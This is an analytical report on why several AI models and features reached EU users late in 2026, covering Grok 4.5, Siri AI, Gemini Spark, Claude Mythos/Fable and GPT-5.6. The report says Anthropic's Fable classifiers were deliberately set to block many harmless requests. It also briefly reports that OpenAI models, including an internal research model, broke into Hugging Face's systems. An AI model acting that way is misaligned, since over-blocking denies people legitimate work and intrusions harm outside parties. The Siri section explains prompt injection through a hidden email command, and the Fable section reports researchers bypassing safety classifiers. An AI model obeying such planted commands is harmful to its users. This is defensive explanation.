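| Date | Days after launch | Event |
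|---|---|---|
| 8 July | 0 | Launch outside the EU; date on the training summary |
| 14 July | 6 | Official date of placing on the EU market; date on the model card |
| 17 July | 9 | SpaceXAI announces access for EU users of the API console |
| 21 July | 13 | Tech Dev Notes logs the removal of the old EU notice |

The official date could still be right, because a model is on the market as soon as it is available through one channel. SpaceXAI may have opened access through its coding tool, Grok Build, or the code editor Cursor a few days before the API console. In *Grok 4.5 is now available!*, Cursor originally promised EU access "in the coming weeks" and later added an undated sentence saying that the model is available everywhere. For programmers who use the API, the better-documented delay is nine days.

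The block was easy to get around with a VPN. In the Cursor forum thread *Share your Thoughts on Grok 4.5!*, one user in the EU reported testing the model this way, and Cursor told another user that it generally doesn't ban people for using a VPN. A third user, who paid for Cursor's Ultra plan, complained of missing the week when Cursor discounted the model.

### Who blamed the AI Act

SpaceXAI's launch notice gave an expected date but no reason for the delay. Cursor, which had trained the model jointly with SpaceXAI, explained it. Cursor was about to join SpaceXAI's group, as SpaceX had agreed in June to buy its parent company, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares, The Star reported.

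In the thread *Grok 4.5 Not showing in Models on 3.10.20*, Cursor told a user who could not find the model that it wasn't initially available in the EU "due to notification requirements under the EU AI Act". It gave nearly the same answer in *Grok 4.5 not showing in agents dropdown or model settings*, and elsewhere called the delay a regulatory requirement of the EU. Whoever wrote these support forum replies may have simplified what the lawyers said, but the replies are consistent and are the closest thing to a company explanation.

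*Grok 4.5 in Cursor Cuts Token Costs, EU Blocked* (Chizhik, 2026) goes further and attributes the block to the Act's obligations for "particularly capable models". Chizhik cites no statement for this and notes that SpaceXAI gave no detailed reason, so the claim is partly inference. Cursor's replies support attributing the block to the AI Act, but they don't mention the model's capabilities or the 10^25 threshold.

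### Whether Grok 4.5 is above the threshold

SpaceXAI has not published the model's training compute. The training summary gives only broad ranges for the amount of data, and the training section of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), a public document on the model's abilities and safeguards, gives no compute figure. The available clues still strongly suggest that training used more than 10^25 operations.

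The Star reported that SpaceXAI trained the model on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips. Suppose it used only 20,000, and that each was no faster than the older H100, with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations per second

10^25 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1.25 million seconds, or about 14 days

The GB300 is considerably faster than the H100, and large training runs usually last for months.

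The model's size is weaker evidence. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) places Grok 4.5's successor in a "1.5T-scale model family", which presumably means 1.5 trillion parameters. Grok 4.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a share of its parameters for each token, and SpaceXAI has not disclosed that share. If it is the same as in Meta's Muse Spark Open, about 5%, Grok 4.5 uses around 77 billion parameters per token and would cross the threshold after training on about 22 trillion tokens. The training summary reports more than ten trillion tokens of text, without giving an upper limit, plus over a billion images and over a million hours each of audio and video.

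Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Grok-3, from early 2025, at about 46 times the threshold. Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI's "most intelligent model yet", was very likely above it too. The duties to evaluate the model and send the AI Office a Model Report therefore almost certainly applied, and xAI had signed the chapter of the Code of Practice that sets them out.

### Which duty could have held it up

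Taken literally, "notification requirements" means telling the Commission that a model is above the threshold, and in that sense Cursor's replies support the threshold explanation. But the timing fits that explanation poorly. The model card gives January 2026 as the cutoff for the pre-training data, and a run on this scale would probably have crossed the threshold well before July, so a notification sent on time would have reached the Commission months before the launch. Since SpaceXAI did not need a reply, notification could have delayed the release only if the company notified late or chose to wait anyway.

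The dates would also fit the Code's two-week wait after a developer confirms its safety framework. If SpaceXAI had confirmed a new framework on 30 June, 14 July would have been the first permitted day. This is a guess, and a company with earlier models above the threshold should already have had a framework.

Cursor may also have used "notification" loosely to mean the Model Report due at release, though the evidence for this is circumstantial. handyai's *Model Drop* noted that Grok 4.5 had no model card at launch, although xAI had published cards for Grok 4 and 4.1. The card that followed is dated 14 July, the official EU release date, and Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Website* (2026) logged it on SpaceXAI's safety page that evening, California time. The card covers several of the risks that the Code requires developers to examine. For example, it reports that Grok 4.5 reproduced 80.4% of the known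 software vulnerabilities in one cybersecurity test and scored 65.5% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

The public card and the confidential Model Report are separate documents, but they draw on much of the same testing. If SpaceXAI finished both in the week after the launch, Europeans were waiting for work that the company had not completed before selling the model to Americans. The card looks hurried. When SpaceXAI revised it on 20 July, the scores of Grok 4.5 and a rival on a web-search test fell from about 85% to 38.4% and 40.7%. Those are also the two models' exact scores on an unrelated database test in the same document, so someone probably copied the wrong numbers.

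Even an unfinished report need not have delayed the release, because the Code allows an interim version under certain conditions. An unfinished risk assessment would have been a better reason to wait. SpaceXAI had less reason to fear a fine, since the Commission could not impose one until 2 August. However, a model that went on sale in July without its paperwork would still have been on sale on that date.

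The training summary is unlikely to have caused the delay. It was dated 8 July, so it was apparently ready at launch, and it can't have taken long to write, since xAI named only the types of websites it collected data from, such as patent databases and community sites. Maynard notes in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the summary puts Grok 4.5 in the same size range for text as an open model with three billion parameters. Maynard also describes xAI as the first company in a collection of 11 such summaries to publish one without signing the Code. This is wrong because xAI signed the safety chapter, and because Meta, which signed none of the Code, is in the same collection.

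One forum user asked Cursor why other new models reached the EU at once and Grok 4.5 didn't. Cursor answered that it had to meet notification requirements before making new models available, but this explains little, because other developers have the same duties. SpaceXAI may have been going through the full procedure for the first time, while also launching a new product. Grok 4 came out on 9 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began, so the company had until August 2027 to make it comply. Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 legally counted as the same model if they came from the same pre-training run. Cursor describes Grok 4.5, however, as built on a newly pre-trained model, and Maynard calls the training summary xAI's first.

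The dates on which the AI Office received the notification and the Model Report would show which of these explanations is right, but neither date is public. An open-ended review is less likely, because SpaceXAI could hardly have named 14 July as the planned date on 8 July if it had been waiting for officials to finish one.

### Data protection and the investigations of Grok

In February 2025, xAI cited data protection when it held back Grok 3 from both Britain and the EU. The notice for Grok 4.5 excluded only the EU, and Chizhik reported that the model was ready for use everywhere else. A problem with personal data would probably have kept the model out of Britain again. The delay was also limited to tools for programmers and office workers. SpaceXAI has heavier GDPR duties for its consumer apps and the social network X, but it had not yet put Grok 4.5 into them in any country.

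The company has unresolved data protection questions in Europe. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in April 2025 into the use of Europeans' public posts on X to train Grok. The summary for Grok 4.5 lists social media posts and people's conversations with Grok among its sources, and states that xAI leaves out X users who have opted out. But the inquiry is a poor explanation for the delay, because it began 15 months before the launch and SpaceXAI released the same model, trained on the same data, in the EU within days.

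The European Commission is investigating Grok under a different law, the Digital Services Act. *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok chatbot* (Jones, 2026) reported in January that the case followed the use of Grok to make sexualised images of women and minors. The Commission wanted to know whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions to the network in the EU, and a senior official said there were grounds to believe it had not. Grok 4.5 produces text and was not on X in July, so the case did not directly concern it. The investigation may have made the company's lawyers more careful, and it could matter more when SpaceXAI puts a newer model into X.

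An ordinary staged rollout is harder to rule out. It could easily account for the three days between the official EU date and the announcement for the API console, but it doesn't explain why only the EU had to wait when most of the world got access to the same servers on the first day.

### Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026, and the second version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives the same date for the EU release. This time the model card was ready on the day. The Commission had gained the power to impose fines ten days earlier, on 2 August. New transparency rules for certain AI systems took effect that same day, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If SpaceXAI had held back Grok 4.5 mainly from fear of penalties, it should have been at least as cautious with Grok 4.6.

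The same document describes Grok 4.6 as a "fine-tuning of Grok 4.5". Legally that makes it the same model, so SpaceXAI had to update its documents but did not have to notify the Commission again. Grok 4.5, which needed a new notification, was late, while Grok 4.6 was on time. This fits Cursor's explanation, but it would fit equally well if the company had been badly prepared in July and had sorted out its paperwork by August. The second summary is fuller than the first. For example, it names Grok 4.3 as a source of synthetic data and mentions a US government list of piracy sites that the company uses when deciding which websites to exclude.

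Grok 4.7 followed later in the year. In early September, SpaceXAI's website was still promoting Grok 4.6. Cursor announced Grok 4.7 as "available today" in its desktop, web and iOS products, in a sentence that made no exception for the EU. This suggests that Europeans got it on the first day, though a dated training summary would be better evidence.

If both successors are further training of Grok 4.5, neither is a good test of whether the July 2026 delay will recur. SpaceXAI's next model from a new pre-training run will be a better test. If that model also reaches the EU a week or two late, some step in the procedure probably takes the company that long each time. If it reaches the EU on release day, the July 2026 delay was more likely a one-off.

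## Apple Intelligence and Gemini Spark: AI features withheld from Europe

Apple and Google have each withheld an AI assistant from European users while offering them the underlying technology in other products. Both assistants can act on a user's behalf in other apps or accounts. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA) for its decision, while Google has given no reason.

### The first wait for Apple Intelligence

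Apple Intelligence is the set of AI features built into Apple's operating systems. Apple announced it in June 2024 and later attributed its delay on EU iPhones and iPads to "regulatory uncertainties" over the Digital Markets Act (DMA), according to MacRumors' *When Is Apple Intelligence Launching in the European Union?* (2024).

Americans got the first Apple Intelligence features in October 2024, and EU iPhone users got them in April 2025 with iOS 18.4, Stan reported. Android Authority's *Apple blesses its EU users with AI features* (2024) reported on 29 October that Mac users in the EU already had the features if they set their device and Siri to US English. Language therefore can't explain why the features reached EU iPhones about five months later than EU Macs.

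MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Rolling Out in the European Union Starting in April 2025* (2024) noted that, despite the block, people in the EU with an American App Store account could use the features on an iPhone set to US English.

The April release included writing tools, custom emoji, a Siri that understood language better, and access to ChatGPT. Most of these work on text or pictures the user gives them, so they were probably easier to reconcile with the DMA than an assistant that operates other apps.

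### Siri AI on five operating systems

Apple announced its assistant Siri AI on 8 June 2026. It released iOS 27 on 14 September, leaving Siri AI out in the EU. In *iOS 27 ist da, doch die größte Neuheit fehlt bei uns*, van Genabith (2026) called Siri AI the update's only really big new feature. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), EU users also don't get an app for returning to past conversations, new writing tools or a Siri mode in the camera. Developers in the EU can't test Siri AI in their iPhone apps.

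The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* lists the Apple services that it has designated under the DMA. They include two operating systems, iOS and iPadOS. Apple's plans for Siri AI follow that list closely:

| Operating system | Device | Designated under the DMA | Siri AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 27 | iPhone | Yes | No |
| iPadOS 27 | iPad | Yes | No |
| watchOS 27 | Apple Watch | No | No, because it needs an iPhone with Siri AI |
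| macOS 27 | Mac | No | Yes |
| visionOS 27 | Vision Pro headset | No | Yes |

A person in Madrid can use Siri AI on a Mac but not on an iPhone. The GDPR protects that person's messages on both devices, so it can't be the reason for the difference.

The list of excluded countries is also consistent with the DMA being the obstacle. Apple defines the EU in a footnote as the 27 member states, so the exclusion doesn't cover Norway, Switzerland or Britain. The GDPR applies in Norway too, so Apple would have had reason to exclude Norway if the GDPR were the obstacle.

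Apple no longer withholds all of Apple Intelligence from the EU. Apple says that EU residents get the newer photo-editing tools, the image generator and the AI features for web browsing on iPhones with iOS 27. They also keep the older writing tools. Godard (2026), in *iPhone, iPad, Mac*, counted ten Apple features missing in the EU in October, but that list includes iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a Mac and needs no AI model.

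Apple said on 13 October that it would also withhold a hardware product from the EU, the $299 HomeView smart home hub, because Siri AI is unavailable on iPhones there, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026).

### How a duty to share can delay an assistant

An ordinary iPhone app runs in isolation from other apps. A rival chatbot can read a message that the user pastes in, but it can't search the Messages app itself. Siri AI is part of the operating system, so Apple can give it access to other apps.

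A user might ask an assistant to send Anna the photos from Saturday's dinner and book the same restaurant again. The assistant has to find Anna in the contacts, search the photo library, identify the restaurant from old messages, send the photos and fill in a form in a booking app. The operating system controls access at every step.

Article 6(7) of the DMA, the interoperability duty, requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective access to the operating system features that its own services use. Once Siri AI can search messages on EU iPhones, a rival assistant must be able to do so too, if the user consents. Apple therefore has to build access for other companies to each such feature, with instructions for developers and permission screens for users. Its engineers built the existing internal version for a single assistant that Apple controls.

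Security makes access for rival assistants harder to build than access for Siri AI. A language model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from the text it is reading. An attacker can hide a command in an email, such as one to forward the latest password-reset message, and an assistant that reads the email may obey. Apple can train Siri AI to resist such attacks and change it quickly if they succeed. It can't retrain a competitor's model, so it would have to build limits into the phone, for example by making the user confirm every payment. Those limits would have to be strict enough to stop attackers, but if they were much stricter than those on Siri AI, the rival would no longer have equal access.

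The DMA allows Apple to protect the operating system with measures that are strictly necessary, proportionate and justified. Apple has to judge whether its measures meet those conditions before it launches a feature. A mistake could lead to a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for a repeated breach, while the AI Act's maximum for developers of general-purpose models is 3%.

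Software companies often build a feature for their own product first and open it to outsiders later. The Commission regards that order as a breach of the DMA in this case, so Apple would have to hold back Siri AI until access for rivals is also ready. The DMA can therefore delay a new assistant even though none of its articles forbids one.

### What Apple and the Commission dispute

Apple says it proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, that would let other assistants safely use the same features as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and phase in the intermediary over 18 months. The Commission calls this a request for an exemption of at least 18 months and says Apple made no concrete proposal that would comply. According to Chan, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could no more grant an exemption than a police officer could exempt a driver from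 the speed limit.

Apple and the Commission agree that, under Apple's plan, Siri AI would have been on EU iPhones for up to a year and a half before rivals had full access. Apple considers that a reasonable transition, while the Commission thinks it could have entrenched Apple in a new market before anyone else could compete.

Apple and the Commission also describe the duty differently. Apple says it would have to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access" to the device, without essential protections. The Commission speaks of equivalent features and user consent. Regnier faulted Apple's ideas on privacy and security grounds. *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes him as saying the company "was simply unable to develop interoperability solutions" that met EU standards. The Commission is therefore not asking for access without safeguards, at least in public. But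 consent does little against hidden commands, because a user who lets an assistant read email has not agreed to the commands a stranger might hide in one.

Outsiders can't easily check who offered what. The Commission's competition department refused an EU access-to-documents request for the correspondence and meeting notes, according to *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI"*.

The Commission is right that Apple itself decided not to launch. Apple could perhaps have offered a reduced version, as Meta did with its chatbot in 2025, since the app for past conversations doesn't obviously need special access to the phone. But the Commission's statement that "nothing in the DMA prohibits" the launch is a narrow defence if the law permits it only on conditions that Apple hasn't met. Apple also has a commercial reason to resist those conditions, because exclusive access to the phone gives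 its assistant an advantage that rivals can't easily overcome with a better model.

Whether the duty is worth a delay depends partly on whether people would use the alternatives. The Commission cites Mozilla's report that Firefox usage on iPhones roughly doubled in France and Germany after the DMA forced Apple to show users a choice of browsers. That is encouraging for rivals, but a list of browsers is far simpler to build than safe access to someone's messages. Markeviciute (2026), a critic of the DMA, asks what measurable benefits it has brought consumers and company founders.

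The Commission has begun to define equal access for AI in Google's case. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how rival AI services should work with Android, and in April it proposed measures that would let them send an email through the user's preferred app, order food or share a photo. Its comparable decisions for Apple concern devices such as watches and headphones. Similar proceedings on Siri AI could reduce Apple's uncertainty, though they take up to six months.

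Relations between Apple and the EU have become more polite. In June Apple accused regulators of a "refusal to engage constructively". *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers a video call on 30 June between Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. By October Apple said it was "working constructively with the EU", but it still gave no release date.

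### Gemini Spark and Personal Intelligence

Google's Gemini Spark is an agent that carries out tasks on the web. With permission, it uses the Chrome browser, saved passwords and accounts the user is already logged in to. It can schedule a flat viewing or start booking a flight, but a person has to approve any payment.

Google extended Spark to more than 160 countries in July 2026. It left out the EEA, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria, and had given no reason by 9 September, according to *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026). Europeans can buy the same subscriptions, including AI Pro, which costs $19.99 a month in the United States. They get the new voice functions in Gmail, an image tool and a builder for small spreadsheet apps, but not Spark.

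Neither the AI Act nor the DMA applies in Britain or Switzerland, so neither law can by itself explain why Google left those countries out. The DMA would otherwise be a plausible explanation, because Android and Chrome are designated services under it and Spark relies on Chrome. Britain has its own competition regime for large platforms, but Switzerland has no close equivalent.

Data protection law more closely matches where Spark is withheld, because the GDPR or a similar law applies in all of these European countries. Spark also raises harder privacy questions than a chatbot. To book a doctor's appointment, it may have to read health information in the user's email, along with messages from people who never agreed to let Google's agent see them.

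Still, the exclusions do not fully match the countries with GDPR-style laws. Brazil has such a law but is not among the four exclusions that Constantin lists. Nigeria has had a data protection act since 2023, but many countries where Google launched Spark also have one. Google may have had a separate reason for excluding Nigeria.

Google may also be withholding Spark for product reasons, even if European law does not forbid it. An agent that works on American travel websites may fail on European ones, and Google may want to see how often it makes costly mistakes before launching it in more markets. Google may also manage the EEA, Switzerland and Britain as a single region, in which case an EU rule could keep Spark out of Switzerland and Britain too.

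When a company withholds a product from both the EU and neighbouring countries, it can be hard to tell why at first. Meta's Muse agent, for example, eventually reached Britain two weeks before the EU. If Google releases Spark in Britain and Switzerland well before the EU, an EU rule becomes a more likely cause. If all three get it at the same time, data protection and convenience both remain plausible.

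Google also kept Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, photos and other Google data to give more personal answers, out of the region at launch. The feature raises some of the same privacy questions as Spark. But Google introduced it in January 2026 only for subscribers in the United States, so Canadians and Australians had to wait too, and the launch alone is weak evidence that European law caused the delay.

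### Why these features are not withheld models

Such cases are easily mistaken for withheld models because the names overlap. "Gemini" is both a family of models and the brand of an assistant. "Apple Intelligence" sounds like a model but covers dozens of features. Readers who see a headline that Europe won't get Gemini Spark may think Google has withheld a new Gemini model, even though Europeans can still use Gemini in a browser.

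Giving a finished model access to a phone's messages or a saved password adds nothing to the training compute counted toward the 10^25 threshold. Only further training for the new job would add to it.

Van Genabith describes Siri AI, for example, as based on Google's Gemini model. If it uses that model on Macs in the EU, keeping Siri AI off iPhones there doesn't avoid any of the duties that come with placing the model on the market.

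Apple also runs smaller models on the phone, but they are very unlikely to reach the threshold. Apple Intelligence takes up at most 14 GB of storage. A single model that filled all of it, at half a byte per parameter, would have 28 billion parameters. By the usual formula, Apple would have to train that model on about 60 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations, nearly four times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

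The AI Act could still delay a feature indirectly. The Code of Practice requires a new risk assessment for some powerful new tools, and control of a browser logged in to the user's accounts could be one of them. This might have added to the wait for Spark in the EU, but it would not explain the wait in Britain or Switzerland.

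## Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6: access limited by developers and the US government

Europeans had trouble getting access to the Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 models, not only to features built on them, mostly for reasons other than EU law. Anthropic thought Mythos was too useful to hackers for an ordinary release, and in June 2026 the US government restricted access to models from both Anthropic and OpenAI on security grounds.

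The table gives the main dates in 2026, with OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra for comparison. ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Model | First release | Access in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early April, to about 50 organisations | From June, for organisations in at least seven EU countries |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June, to the public | Probably 9 June; withdrawn worldwide on 12 June; back on 1 July |
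| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June, to a few vetted partners | ENISA, confirmed on 10 September |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June, to selected US partners | Probably 9 July, with the general release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | ENISA, within about a week |

### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos

Mythos is exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers can use to break in. Anthropic therefore limited Mythos Preview to a trusted-access programme called Project Glasswing, so that companies could find and repair flaws in their own code before criminals exploited them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) names Microsoft, Nvidia and Google among the first participants. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

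On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which relays press reports, lists France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, Australia, India, Japan and South Korea. The last four countries are outside the EU, but organisations there also had to wait until June, which suggests that the AI Act was not the reason for the delay in Europe.

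Anthropic said at the time that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough to release these abilities to everyone. It expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months and wanted defenders to prepare before then. The EU's Code of Practice suggests limiting access to vetted users as a safeguard, so Anthropic had no reason under European law to choose differently.

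*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, sees promise in giving defenders a head start but objects that early access went to companies as large as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. However, small firms in America had no more access than those in Europe.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos in June

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests that could help with hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it.

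Three days after the release, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

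*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in US use of export controls on frontier models. It advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If developers had such checks, a future order could cut off Europeans while Americans kept their access.

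The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, the directive took away a model that was no more dangerous in this respect than others Europeans could still use. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government had at first given the company only verbal evidence, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right.

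Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. 9to5Mac reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, dropped the requirement for an export licence after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on procedures for future releases and report malicious activity.

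The controls ended on 30 June. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after withdrawing it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a "fragile truce". Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited a little longer, because Anthropic promised only to restore those channels "as quickly as possible".

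Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, was well above the 10^25 threshold, so Fable 5 is almost certainly far above it too. The AI Act's evaluation duties therefore applied to Fable 5 in the EU, but Anthropic gave Europeans and Americans the same date for its return. American policy caused the difference in access to Mythos 5. After the US government approved this on 26 June, Anthropic restored the model for a group of US organisations, while its international partners had to keep waiting.

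### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to limit the upcoming release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government. Axios said this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI began a limited preview the next day, which the AFP report in Digital Journal described as restricted to the United States.

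On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order directing federal agencies to set up a framework under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a broader release (Fortune, 2026). The agencies were still developing the framework when OpenAI received its request. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but the government had forced a competitor to withdraw its best models 13 days earlier.

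OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners". The company also gave its own reason for a gradual release. Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, stayed below the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety policy treats as critical in the company's tests, but OpenAI acknowledged that tests can't cover every way people might use a model.

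The government's request is still the better explanation for why so few organisations got GPT-5.6 at first. The limited preview included Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI described as comparable to GPT-5.5, which was already public. OpenAI did report stronger cybersecurity abilities in all three models, so caution may also have played some part in holding back Terra.

Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported that the general release would follow on 9 July. OpenAI had said it would release the models in ChatGPT, its programming tool Codex and the API. Europeans use all three, so they probably got GPT-5.6 that day, 13 days after the first American partners and at the same time as almost everyone else in the United States.

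If only government testers get early access to a model, an American review makes European and American customers wait equally long. Europe falls behind when the government also lets selected American companies start using the model. Thirteen days is a short lead for most purposes, but a security team could use it to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same model.

### ENISA's three-month wait for Mythos 5

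EU officials feared that attackers could use Mythos against important computer systems in Europe, and they wanted ENISA to have access to it. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups demanded this access in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing on 6 May, citing the short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the hearing that her office had talked to Anthropic but had not obtained access.

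LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission in May to offer access to a new OpenAI model with uses similar to those of Mythos. Some people at the hearing were less worried about going without Mythos. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said companies were already repairing their software successfully with less sophisticated models.

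Anthropic told the Commission at the end of May that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) first reported this on 1 June. The next day SiliconANGLE, citing the Financial Times, reported that ENISA had received access, and on 17 June CEPS also listed the agency as a Mythos user. Those accounts seem to have been premature. The Commission confirmed only on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it.

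That was 101 days after the Bloomberg report, and the US export controls were in force for only 18 of them. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Anthropic and the EU spent months negotiating the nature and scope of the access, which they limited to defensive use. US policy may also have contributed to the delay after the controls ended, since Anthropic said then that it was still coordinating with the US government on access for its international partners. It is unclear how much of the remaining delay was due to the US government and how much to the negotiations.

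Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) slightly overstates the EU's access, because Anthropic already had a newer version, Mythos 5.1. A Commission spokesperson told Techzine that ENISA did not have that version. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, did not have it either, according to an unnamed source.

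ENISA got GPT-6 Astra much faster, within about a week of its release on 3 September. OpenAI deserves some credit for that, but the comparison is not quite fair to Anthropic. OpenAI had been offering the EU access since May, and The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) notes that ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, so much of the negotiating was probably over before Astra came out. Anthropic was also being asked for a version of its model with fewer safeguards, which it had never offered to the public.

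The Commission and ENISA are preparing a European plan for access to advanced models. It includes a secure testing platform, which they aim to have ready by the end of 2026. A standard procedure could shorten the next negotiation, but the EU would still need the developer's consent, and another American export order could still block access.

### Can the AI Office evaluate a model that is not sold in the EU?

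While ENISA was waiting, Commission officials pointed to the AI Act. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in May that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed. Sioli said Anthropic would be subject to her office's jurisdiction if it wanted to operate in the EU. But the Act's duties apply to particular models, so selling one Claude model in Europe does not automatically bring Anthropic's other models under the Act.

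A model can be on the EU market without being on public sale. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* quotes the Act's definition, which covers supplying a model for use as well as for distribution. Supplying Mythos Preview to a company in France under Project Glasswing seems to fit that definition, even though Anthropic vetted the company first.

Anthropic could answer that Glasswing was a trial before release and therefore exempt under Article 2(8), which covers research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. That argument was more convincing in April than in June, when Anthropic was expanding the programme to about 200 organisations using the model to protect their own software.

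The case for covering Mythos 5 is stronger because it shares its underlying model with Fable 5. The Commission treats versions from the same pre-training run as one model, so the model behind Mythos 5 was very probably on the EU market once Europeans could use Fable 5. The AI Office had a much weaker case for covering Mythos Preview in April, unless some of the first 50 partners were already using it in the EU.

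### Models that never leave the company

The Act is less clear about models that only their developers use. Developers commonly use a model internally before releasing it. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. Such a model can still affect outsiders. Andrš (2026) raises the question of coverage in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* because OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI itself reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

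The European Commission's guidelines cover internal use of a model if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*, a guide by the law firm Weil, gives the example of a financial company's model that only staff use, which the Act covers if the company relies on it to advise clients. According to the guide, the Act doesn't cover a model that helps employees draft internal reports and has no effect on anyone outside the company. An unreleased model that writes part of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe would fall somewhere between these two examples.

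Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, looks for a broader basis in the Act itself. Article 2 offers four possible routes:

- A developer puts an AI system into service in the EU, which can include supplying it for the developer's own use there.
- A developer places a system on the EU market, which might include making it available internally for business use.
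- An organisation located in the EU uses the system, as when staff at an American developer's Irish office work with it.
- People in the EU use the system's output, even if the system runs elsewhere.

All four routes concern AI systems, while the duty to evaluate applies to general-purpose models. For models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market, not putting into service. A developer can therefore argue that a model used only internally is outside the Act. Apollo Research replies, citing Recital 97, that an internal system built on a general-purpose model can bring that model within the Act. This is plausible, but a recital can't easily add a duty that the articles leave out.

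Models developed and used solely for scientific research and development are also exempt. This exemption could matter a great deal for frontier developers, which increasingly use their models to help build the next ones and might call that scientific research. The obvious objection is that the next model is a commercial product, so research is not the only purpose.

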